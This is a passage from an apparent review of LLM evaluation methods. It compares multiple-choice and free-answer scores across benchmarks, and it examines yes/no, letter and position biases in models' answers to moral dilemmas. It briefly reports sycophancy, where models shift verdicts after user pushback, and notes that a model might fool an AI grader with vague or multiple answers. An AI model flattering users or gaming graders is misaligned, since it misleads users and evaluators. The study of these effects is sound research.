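No program can check free-text answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), so people graded replies from four leading models. The best models at matching replies to a reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Models that graded without a reference answer did worse. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini graded this way, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

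The human graders were not experts in every subject, so they too compared the replies with the reference. Their agreement with the matching models therefore shows that models can do this comparison as well as people, but not that the reference is correct or the only correct answer.

The second problem affects many questions. "Which of these is a noble gas?" has one correct answer if the list contains only one noble gas, but several if there is no list. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single answer without the options. This removed more than half of the questions, leaving 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, with a larger share of science and mathematics than before.

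Without the options, scores on the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%. The multiple-choice scores cover the same filtered questions, so ambiguity probably explains little of the fall.

The ranking of models changed too. R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped on MMLU-Pro, WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA-Diamond, and several GPT models rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that commercial developers tune their models for conversation, where users don't supply a list of answers.

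Running 17 models on both benchmarks cost no more with answer matching than with multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when they saw options. They often solved the problem first, failed to find their answer in the list, and then started again or worked through the options one by one.

### Chatbots that can search the web

Chatbots that can search the web still do better when they see the options. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on questions about the day's BBC news in six languages. They asked one day's 150 questions both with five options and without any. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of them, so there were 850 pairs of answers in total.

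The six chatbots got 86.9% right with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without the options, depending on which of three models graded the answers. Removing the options lowered scores by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot. The chatbots' ranking was the same in both formats and with every grader.

Blind guessing can't explain the whole gap of about 16 points, because the list of options would have added only about 6 if the chatbots had guessed evenly among the five whenever they lacked the answer. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 answers, so inconsistent grading doesn't explain the gap either, although they could all have been too strict in the same way.

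Some of the questions may also have been unclear without the options. In the main study, one asked what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that finds the 10–12% figure can check it against a list of options, but without the list it has no indication that the answer key uses another source.

### What makes up the gap

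A score can therefore fall because the model no longer has the options to help it, because some questions are ambiguous without them, or because graders reject acceptable answers. The two scores alone don't show how much each cause contributes. Piercy and colleagues added further tests that separate some of these effects.

The researchers ran Gemini 3.6 Flash and three agents (systems that search a video in several steps) on six video benchmarks. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated each free answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. The researchers needed a pass mark to turn these ratings into right and wrong answers. The next table averages over all benchmarks, systems and graders.

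| Pass mark | Free answers that pass | Gap below multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ("half correct") | 61.8% | 13.0 points |
| 60 | 59.6% | 15.2 points |
| 70 | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| 80 ("mostly correct") | 45.7% | 29.1 points |
| 90 | 32.5% | 42.2 points |

The answers are the same in every row, yet the gap more than triples. Piercy and colleagues chose a pass mark of 80 in advance because the grading instructions define it as "mostly correct". Choosing it in advance kept them from picking a mark to suit their argument, but it doesn't make an answer rated 79 wrong. Any report of such a gap should state the pass mark.

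They also had a model match each free answer to the closest option, without showing it the video. If free answers scored lower only because of their wording, this should raise the score to the multiple-choice level. The results for Gemini 3.6 Flash vary widely between benchmarks. Scores are in per cent, and the pass mark is 80.

| | Chance | Options, no video | Options and video | Free answer, Claude grading | Free answer, GPT grading | Free answer matched to an option |
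|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 54.0 | 77.1 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 22.6 | 30.2 | 73.9 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 63.8 | 56.0 | 67.7 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 64.2 | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 69.8 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 49.3 |

On EgoSchema, the gap is 50 to 58 points if we use the graders' verdicts and 7 points if we match the free answers to the options. EgoSchema's options are long summaries, so a free answer can easily lose marks for leaving out a detail and still resemble the correct option more than any other. On Video-MME v2, matching closes only a small part of the gap, leaving 19 points.

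Matching may overstate what the model knew. The matcher sees the question and the options, so it can benefit from the same cues as any other model. As we saw earlier, a model asked only to extract answers sometimes supplied its own. Hanna and Feng's hidden-option test has the same weakness because it also ends by matching text to the printed list.

Finally, Piercy and colleagues let the agents search each video without seeing the options, then revealed the options just before the final answer. None of the 18 scores (three agents on six benchmarks) fell more than 3.4 points below the corresponding score with options shown from the start. Seeing the options earlier therefore did little to improve the search.

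Seeing the options at the end of its search helped an agent called Gaia a great deal with its final answers on Video-MME v2. Gaia scored 67.8% with options from the start and 66.6% when it saw them only at the end. When a matcher used the same searches' free answers to pick the closest option, the score was 47.2%. An agent choosing for itself can compare all of its evidence with each option, while a matcher has only what the agent wrote. The agent can also eliminate options or exploit their wording, so this experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better use of the evidence.

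### Similar rankings, different answers

Researchers sometimes defend multiple choice by showing that it ranks models much as free answers do. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about hospital patients' discharge notes. They compared 23 models' multiple-choice accuracy with the scores GPT-5.4 gave their free answers about a subset of 200 patients. On questions about the content of the notes, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.948 and a rank correlation of 0.879. Kim and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a practical way to run the benchmark at scale.

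The correlation is high largely because the models' multiple-choice scores range widely, from 43% to 98%. Among the 13 models that scored above 85%, the correlation calculated from the published scores is only 0.66. The next table lists four models with nearly the same multiple-choice score.

| | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92.4% | 85.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 92.8% | 75.7% |
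| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.0% | 61.9% |

A hospital choosing between these models would learn almost nothing from the first column. Some differences in the second may come from the grading rules. A reply scores zero if it contradicts the patient's notes or adds an invented dose, even if its main conclusion is right. A model answering multiple-choice questions has no opportunity to add such errors to a correct answer.

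Researchers have to compare a model's answers question by question to see whether it gets the same questions right in both formats. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, did this with 1,080 questions about recordings between ten minutes and almost three hours long. Each question had a multiple-choice version and an open version, which a panel of models graded against a list of criteria.

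Huang and colleagues compared the two versions for five commercial models from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen families. The free answers earned 53.8% of the available marks when the model had chosen the right option and 34.1% when it had chosen a wrong one. The researchers calculated an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.65, which is the probability that a free answer from the first group scores higher than one from the second, with ties counted as half. The AUC would be 0.5 if the multiple-choice result carried no information about the free answer and 1 if it separated good answers from bad ones perfectly.

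The disagreement is easier to see if we count a free answer as a pass if it earns at least 80% of the marks and a fail if it earns 20% or less. About 39% of the pairs fall between these limits. The rest divide as follows, as shares of all pairs.

| | Free answer passes | Free answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right option | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong option | 6% | 15% |

Among the clear cases, a model that picked the right option gave a good free answer only slightly more than half the time. The formats disagreed in about two-fifths of all the clear cases.

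For one recording, the models had to say when the first customer testimonial began. The options gave them four places to check, 06:42, 08:12, 08:24 and 09:10, and all five models correctly chose 08:12. Without the options, they answered 01:14, 04:55, 05:28, 08:31 and 08:44. The graders allowed an error of five seconds, but a more lenient rule would hardly have helped, because each of these answers was closer to a wrong option than to 08:12.

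The options can also mislead models. When asked to summarise part of another recording, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw the list. Cases like this make up part of the 6%, and they show that multiple choice is not simply an easier version of the free-text test.

(Part of the weak agreement comes from the marking scheme. The criteria award marks for supporting details and for correct timings, while the multiple-choice key checks only the main answer. A model can know that answer and still lose marks.)

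On the same benchmark, Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning. Across these 15 setups, the published average scores for the two formats are highly correlated (0.93). Most of this correlation comes from the gap between the five commercial models and the weaker open ones. Among the commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash ranks fourth on multiple choice and first on free answers.

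An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Three models score 80%, 60% and 40% with options and 60%, 40% and 20% without them. The correlation across models is exactly 1. Now suppose that, for each model, getting a question right in one format makes it no more likely to get that question right in the other. The strongest model would then be

- right in both formats on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of questions,
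- right only with options on 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%,
- right only without them on 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, and
- wrong in both on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

Its results in the two formats would differ on 44% of the questions, even though its score in one format perfectly predicts its score in the other. Real models' results match more often than this, but we can't work out how much more often from the correlation between total scores.

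Suzgun and colleagues published only totals for their format check. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 71% without them, so at least 16% of the answers changed between right and wrong. As many as 42% could have changed, if the chatbots correctly answered without the options every question they had missed with them.

### The case for repairing multiple choice

Evaluators don't have to abandon multiple choice because of these problems. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) accept most of the criticism. They argue that the format is poor at testing whether a model can produce an answer, doesn't resemble how people use models, and tests knowledge incompletely. They favour formats in which the model constructs and explains its answer. But they think multiple choice remains useful for some purposes, and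 that many of its faults come from badly made questions, which educational testers have long experience in fixing.

Their remedies include guidelines for writing questions, scoring rules that discourage guessing, and Item Response Theory, a family of statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. These estimates help evaluators build harder tests. A traditional scoring rule subtracts 1/(K − 1) of a point for each wrong answer to a K-option question, so blind guessing earns nothing on average. This rule wouldn't correct for the cues described above, because a model that uses them does better than blind guessing.

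Selch and colleagues first tried to remove those cues by editing the wrong options. Too many cues remained, so they had a model rewrite every option as a set of short labelled fields, which limited differences in style and length. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy when it answered without the paper fell from 57.6% to 34.0%, much closer to the 25% expected by chance. They checked a fifth of the rewritten items by hand to make sure the meaning had not changed.

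Screening out easy questions is less reliable. Huang and colleagues discarded questions that a language model could answer without the recording, but GPT-5.4 still got 41% of the remaining ones right from the question and options alone. The answer key can also contain errors. When Piercy and colleagues commissioned new annotations for LVBench, the annotators changed the answer marked correct for 313 of the 1,530 questions. Removing the options would not have fixed those errors, because grading a free-text answer also requires a correct reference.

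Another advantage of multiple choice is that two evaluators will give the same letter the same mark, which free answers don't guarantee. In Piercy and colleagues' tests, the two graders' totals for the same answers differed by up to 11.9 points at a pass mark of 80, enough to change the order of the systems. On NExT-QA, Gaia came third of four when Claude graded the answers and first when GPT-5.4 mini did.

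When Chandak and colleagues changed the model that did the matching, the rankings changed much less. Their task was easier to grade, with a yes-or-no decision on questions that had a single correct answer. They did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving vague replies or several answers. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores until someone has ruled this out, since a model that does well only when another model grades it is suspect.

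## Crossed experiments on moral and value dilemmas

A model that answers "no" to a moral question may be rejecting the action, or it may be biased towards the word "no" or the option printed last. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) includes one version of this question with the instruction "Answer only with Yes or No" and another with "No or Yes". Swapping the words tests for position bias but not for a preference for either word, because "yes" still means pulling the lever. Asking whether the model opposes pulling the lever would change what "yes" means, but "yes" would still come first.

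A crossed experiment varies each of these features independently and tests every combination. Didenko and colleagues describe an early one by Brucks and Toubia, who varied five features with two settings each. GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 versions of the prompt removed this bias. Averaging doesn't show how much each feature contributes to it.

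*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) measures the sources separately, using 20 established dilemmas about subjects such as sacrificing some people for others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. In each, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million separate requests. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

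### Flip pairs, stance and bias

Huang's basic unit is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the answer. For the answer word, the questions are "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", both about the rule-breaking course. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours that course when favouring it takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

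stance z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias b = p₊ − p₋.

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. Its stance is 0.30 + 0.90 − 1 = +0.20, slightly in favour of the course of action, and its bias is 0.30 − 0.90 = −0.60, a strong tendency to answer "no". An evaluator would report that the model disapproves if they asked only the first question, but that it approves if they asked only the second.

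Cheung, Maier and Lieder had already found in 2025 that models often give the same answer to both questions, far more than people do. A model that always says "no" has a stance of 0 and a bias of −1. But if "yes" comes first in both questions, the bias combines a pull towards a word with a pull towards a position. Huang therefore repeated each pair with "no" printed first. Write d for the bias under each printed order. When "yes" comes first, a preference for "yes" and a preference for the first word push the same way, and when "no" comes first they push in opposite directions:

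d(yes first) = word + position

d(no first) = word − position.

Half the sum of the two biases is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the position.

The table shows selected results. A negative word effect is a pull towards "no", and a negative position effect is a pull towards the word printed last. The last column comes from a separate test with lettered answers, explained below.

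| Configuration | Bias, "yes" first | Word | Position | Pull towards affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
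| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything when "yes" was printed first. When "no" was printed first, its preferences for the word "no" and for the second option worked against each other, leaving a bias of −0.48. These figures are incomplete because many of Sonnet 4.5's replies did not follow the required format. Only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four answers were complete, and most of the unusable replies came from prompts with "no" first. The separate effects of word and position are therefore less certain than the direction of the overall bias.

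Position effects also changed with the answer format. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the last option when it answered "yes" or "no" (−0.13), but towards the first when it answered with a plus or minus sign (+0.13). A position bias measured in one format may therefore differ in size, or even direction, in another.

### Attachment to the affirmative verdict

In a plain yes-or-no question, "yes" is both a word and an affirmation, so swapping the printed order cannot show whether a model favors the word or the affirmation. Huang next had models reply with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Huang swapped the meanings of the letters, the order of the answers and the verb ("approve" or "oppose"), making eight versions of each question.

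Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position. It also cancels the model's stance, because favouring a course means affirming one verb and denying the other. This leaves the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones, which Huang calls verdict attachment. GPT-5.6-Luna's +0.42 means it affirmed about 71% of the time, even though half the questions asked about approval and half about opposition. This tendency persisted with other labels and with more reasoning, at between +0.16 and +0.42.

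Huang concludes that an audit of yes-or-no answers can miss a large attachment of this kind, and would rank Luna among the best models and Sonnet 4.5 as the worst. The first claim needs more support, because a pull towards affirming should produce extra "yes" answers to a yes-or-no question. If the effects are additive, Luna's +0.42 would have appeared in the word column unless an opposite pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" had cancelled it.

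Huang's other tests show no sign of such a pull. With the Chinese words for yes and no as arbitrary labels, Luna favoured neither word, and with "I do" and "I do not" it leaned towards "I do" (+0.29). The pull may therefore arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a code. In that case, the yes-or-no audit would have missed nothing in the format it tested.

The size of the attachment also depends on the wording of the question. In a later test, Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with full questions about each course of action, such as whether to pull the lever and whether to leave it alone. Luna's attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a pull towards "no" of −0.29 appeared in its plain yes-or-no answers. In Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the existing pull towards "no" grew.

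Changes in the model over time can't explain Luna's drop. When Huang resent Luna the same prompts some days later, about 14% of individual answers changed, but its average stance moved by only 0.001. The +0.42 figure therefore describes Luna's answers to questions that use this pair of verbs.

Huang still found at least one bias in 20 of the 23 configurations after correcting for the number of comparisons and ignoring effects of 0.05 or less. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort.

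### Why bias shows mainly on close dilemmas

A push of fixed size mainly changes the answers to close questions, as in the earlier log-odds examples, so the averages above depend on which dilemmas the experiment includes. To separate the effect of the push from the choice of dilemmas, Huang first measured each model's stance with ratings rather than yes-or-no answers.

The models rated how acceptable each course was, in 24 versions with different scales and wordings. Huang rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted the average for the rule-keeping course from the average for the rule-breaking one. The result, θ, runs from −1 to +1. Huang then fitted the model's binary answers with

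p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter m measures how far the wording shifts the stance, and s sets how gradually the answer changes as the stance crosses zero. With a small s, the answer jumps from almost always "against" to almost always "for".

For Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, the best fit for the answer word was m = −0.229 and s = 0.218. The table gives the formula's predictions for three of the dilemmas.

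| Dilemma | θ | p₊ | p₋ | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | −0.89 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.04 |
| Tax | +0.02 | 0.28 | 0.76 | +0.04 | −0.48 |
| Tyrannicide | +0.59 | 0.84 | 0.98 | +0.82 | −0.14 |

The push is the same in every row, but it produces a large bias only on the tax dilemma, where the model rates the two courses of action almost equally.

A small average bias can therefore have several explanations. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a word effect of only +0.01 even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, which is fairly good evidence that the word has little influence. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and the fit suggests two larger pulls that most of the dilemmas could not reveal. Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data provide little evidence of how much the wording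 could influence it.

Huang tested the formula on ten new dilemmas with Haiku 4.5, fixing the predictions before reading any of its binary answers. The predicted average effect was −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, and the observed averages were −0.49 and −0.32. The formula did much worse on individual dilemmas, where its predictions correlated with the results at only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for position. For position, assuming the same average as on the original dilemmas would have come closer than the formula did. The fit helps explain why the bias varies, but evaluators can't rely on it to correct a single answer.

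A much larger set of 240 moral vignettes shows a similar pattern. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked 11 models whether the action in each vignette was wrong and whether it was acceptable, with the answer words in both orders. When nobody challenged the model, the surplus of "yes" or "no" answers was at most 6.6 percentage points. Most of the vignettes were clear cases for the models, which may be why the bias was so much smaller than on Huang's dilemmas.

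The bias often shifted when a user reacted to the model's first answer. Huang and Zhang tested ten models with nine follow-up lines from the user, and compared replies with and without each line. Eight of the lines contradicted the answer, challenged it or insulted the model, and one supported the answer. The bias shifted towards "no" in 37 of the 90 combinations of model and line, and towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26.4 points towards "no", in Sonnet 4.6 after the user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict.

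Huang and Zhang also point out that averaging the two questions cancels a bias only if both answers can shift by the full amount. Suppose that, without the bias, a model would say "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 50% of the time and to "Was it acceptable?" 10% of the time. The average share of "wrong" verdicts is (50 + 90) / 2 = 70%. A bias that removes 20 points of "yes" lowers the first figure to 30%, but the second can fall only 10 points, to zero. The average becomes (30 + 100) / 2 = 65%, which is five points too low.

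### Ratings, balanced answers and free text

If the answer code causes these biases, an evaluator can try removing it. Huang showed models each dilemma with its two courses of action and asked them to state a decision in their own words. In one version of the request, Huang wrote "You must decide. What would you do?" and told the model not to answer with yes, no or a letter. Two other models, from different companies, then recorded the course chosen in each reply, or recorded no clear choice.

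Both transcribing models recorded a clear choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 replies. They gave the same classification 99.3% of the time, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice at all. This is strong evidence that the written decisions were easy to interpret, but weaker evidence that the models that wrote them had a firm view, since the request pressed them to decide.

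Huang then compared three measures of stance that avoid or balance the answer code: the ratings, the balanced binary answers (z) and the transcribed free text. For each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text stance on the 18 dilemmas with each of the other two measures. The median correlation across 21 configurations was 0.87 in both comparisons.

A correlation of 0.87 means that the methods rank the dilemmas in much the same order, from those where a model most opposes breaking the rule to those where it most favours breaking it. The methods can still give different answers on a close dilemma. They can also share a fault, because all three use the same story and describe the same two courses of action.

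The agreement is more persuasive when a model departs from the others. On a dilemma set in Rwanda, most models rated the sacrificial course much worse than the alternative (about −0.67 on average), while Gemini 3 Flash rated it far better (+0.99). Huang read about 20 of Gemini's replies to its most unusual dilemmas. Gemini argued for the sacrificial course before giving the number and also chose that course in its free-text decisions, so a misread scale could not have produced this difference.

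### A model that always answers "B"

Evaluators who use lettered options usually counterbalance them, so that each option is A in half the runs and B in the other half. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show how this can hide the fact that a model always gives the same letter. They tested nine models on 18 dilemmas, mostly workplace trade-offs such as confidentiality against care. The prompts were in Korean and asked for a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 20 times in each order.

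Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the first value, say confidentiality, when that value is option A, and p₋ the probability when it is option B.

| | p₊ | p₋ | Average | Stance z | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses confidentiality | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "B" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The last two models have the same average and the same stance, so an evaluator needs the bias to tell them apart. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 behaved like the model in the last row. It answered "B" in all 20 runs under both orders, and its average was exactly 0.5. On the same dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options switched places and chose the same value 93% of the time.

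When a model tends to choose a particular answer letter, a stance of zero is not evidence that it is neutral, because that tendency may hide a weaker preference between the options.

Won and colleagues measure how firmly a model commits by averaging |P − 0.5| × 2 over dilemmas, where P is the counterbalanced probability of one value. For each dilemma, this quantity is the absolute value of the stance z. They also report the share of dilemmas with a position lock, meaning the majority letter is the same under both orders.

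Across the nine models, the index and the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986. Won and colleagues warn that this largely follows from how the index is calculated. A locked dilemma has an average near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, so a model with half its dilemmas locked can't score much above 0.5. Opus 4.8 had 11 of 18 locked, which caps its index at about 0.39, and it scored 0.34. A strong negative correlation would appear in any group of models that differ widely in their share of locked dilemmas and choose firmly on the others.

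The dilemmas without a lock are more informative. Opus 4.8 scored 0.62 on its seven, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 on its nine, and GPT-5.5, which had no locks, scored 0.95 on all 18. These scores are somewhat inflated, because excluding locked dilemmas also excludes many that are balanced for the model.

Some locks also arise by chance. A model that answers at random gives each letter a majority in about 41.2% of sets of 20 runs and ties in the other 17.6%. The probability that the same letter wins a majority under both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 dilemmas in 18. Chance would not easily explain Opus 4.8's 11 locks or DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 18, but it could easily explain Sonnet 5's nine.

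The rule for extracting an answer from a reply can also create a lock. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined to choose, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B." The original program extracted a letter from these refusals and recorded a lock. That lock disappeared when Won and colleagues accepted only replies that began with A or B.

Averaging can also produce a clear result that appears in none of the individual runs. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and read the answers from first-token probabilities. They tested each model on six groups of violations of decreasing severity, in both orders. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and group, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of moral principles or, where inconsistent choices prevented a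 ranking, changed those inconsistencies.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged over both orders and all six groups, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single group and order. Order explains only part of this mismatch, because the violations also differed between groups and a model could reasonably rank them differently.

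### The same model through different routes

Won and colleagues first collected answers through the programs people typically use with each company's models. They then retested three models through the companies' own programming interfaces, and once more with reasoning enabled. The table gives the commitment index, with the number of locked dilemmas out of 18 in brackets.

| | Original program | Direct interface, no reasoning | Direct interface, reasoning enabled |
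|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18) | – | 0.63 (4) |

In the first column, DeepSeek appears to have almost no commitments and Opus appears to have few. In the last, both are at about the same level as Sonnet. DeepSeek's middle result is missing because it returns an empty reply through the direct interface unless it has room to reason. Its large change therefore combines the effects of a different program and of reasoning.

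For Opus, switching programs while keeping reasoning off accounted for nearly all the rise in the index. One possible cause is the hidden text that such programs add to the prompt. Huang intercepted the requests sent by Claude's command-line program and found that, by default, it added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools. Some extra text remained even at the minimum settings.

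To test whether added text matters, Won and colleagues gave Opus a system prompt of their own through the direct interface. The prompt changed the probability of choosing a given value by 0.17 on average and ended the model's refusals, which had made up 85 of 720 replies without it. But it did not reproduce the original program's answers, so it remains unknown why the program and the direct interface gave different answers.

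Some disagreements between models are too large for position locks to explain, because a fully locked model stays near an even split of 0.5. On ten dilemmas, GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 favoured opposite values, and each was more than 0.1 away from an even split.

### What reasoning changes

In Huang's experiment, reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases. With "yes" printed first, Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Opus 5's from −0.32 to −0.04. But in Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect (−0.13 to −0.02) and left the bias towards "no" about the same. In GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning effort raised the bias from +0.01 to +0.19, and high effort brought it down only to +0.11.

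Luna's results show why it helps to measure the effects separately. As its reasoning setting rose from none to high, its yes-or-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, but its preference for affirming in lettered answers fell from +0.42 to +0.22. An evaluator who measured only the yes-or-no bias would have concluded that reasoning had no effect.

A reasoning setting also doesn't guarantee that a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of Huang's requests. In Won and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 reasoned in only 127 of 720 replies at maximum effort, and it never reasoned on nine of the 18 dilemmas.

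This weakens the evidence that reasoning unlocked Opus 4.8. Its locks fell from seven to four when Won and colleagues enabled reasoning, but a drop of three could easily be due to chance. The evidence for Sonnet 5 is also weak because, although it reasoned in 83% of replies, its number of locks had never clearly exceeded the chance level.

Won and colleagues also tested Opus 5 at five levels of reasoning effort, with the dilemmas in English. The share of replies with reasoning rose from zero to 21.8%, while the commitment index and the number of locks hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the locks are not caused by a small reasoning budget. But Opus 5 had only one locked dilemma at the lowest level, so the number had almost no room to fall.

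That near-absence of locks contrasts with Huang's results for the same model. Without reasoning, Opus 5 leaned towards B by 0.32 in Huang's lettered questions, choosing it about 66% of the time wherever B appeared. The lean vanished when the labels were 1 and 2. The choice of dilemmas may explain the difference. Twelve of Huang's 18 were close for Opus 5, while its index of 0.95 on the English dilemmas shows a clear preference on nearly all of them. The logistic formula predicts that a preference for a letter would rarely change the model's choice when it clearly prefers one option.

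As in the reordering experiments, reasoning weakens some biases in some models and leaves others in place. The evaluator also has to check whether the model reasoned at all.

### Few dilemmas and no true stance

These experiments are smaller than they look from the number of requests. Huang's 1.35 million requests measure each model's answers to 18 dilemmas very precisely, but they can't show how the model would answer other dilemmas. Huang's error margins account for this by resampling the dilemmas. In a simulation, however, margins meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 90% of the time, so effects whose margins barely exclude zero deserve little weight.

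Nineteen of Huang's 20 stories are word-for-word copies of published texts that the models may have seen in training. A model's ratings, binary answers and free text could therefore agree because all three repeat a familiar discussion of the dilemma. Won and colleagues wrote their own dilemmas, which avoids much of this problem, but they did not check whether the options represent the values named in their labels.

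Neither experiment has an independent record of a model's actual stance. Huang treats agreement between methods as a reason to trust them. Won and colleagues reject the idea of a single true value and don't treat the answers given with reasoning as more genuine. Both positions are compatible with the practical point that an answer gives no information about the value chosen if the model picks "B" whatever it stands for. Choosing between two readings that both follow the content is harder, because the experiments give no grounds for calling one of them correct.

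A model can also change while its name stays the same. Huang sent matching questions to Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using the same program and no reasoning both times. One measure of its order effect roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes-or-no bias stayed at −0.273.

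## Experiments that let the model decline to choose

In the crossed experiments, models had to pick a side even in free text, so the results can't show whether they would have picked one without being required to. To find out, researchers can offer a neutral option, a scale with a midpoint or an open answer. They then have to decide how to count replies such as "it depends", and that decision can affect the result as much as the new option does.

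### Early tests with surveys

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on a left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian scale. Ten of the 12 earlier papers that gave this test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

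Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the same propositions and options without that instruction. Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never made a valid choice, and the fourth GPT model made only one. Mistral 7B v0.1, the most compliant model, chose an option for 75.8% of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 emphasised the model's inability to express an opinion, but only 6 were refusals. Arguments for both sides appeared in 63 replies and arguments for just one side in 22, so some invalid replies still leaned towards an answer.

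Stronger instructions got some models to choose, but not others. The Llama 2 models chose an option when told that they had to, but stopped choosing when the prompt also included "or I will lose my job". The two GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers to any version of the prompt, whatever threat it contained.

In a final test, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B v0.1 wrote about each proposition in their own words, for example in a blog post, and GPT-4 classified the texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in its own text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

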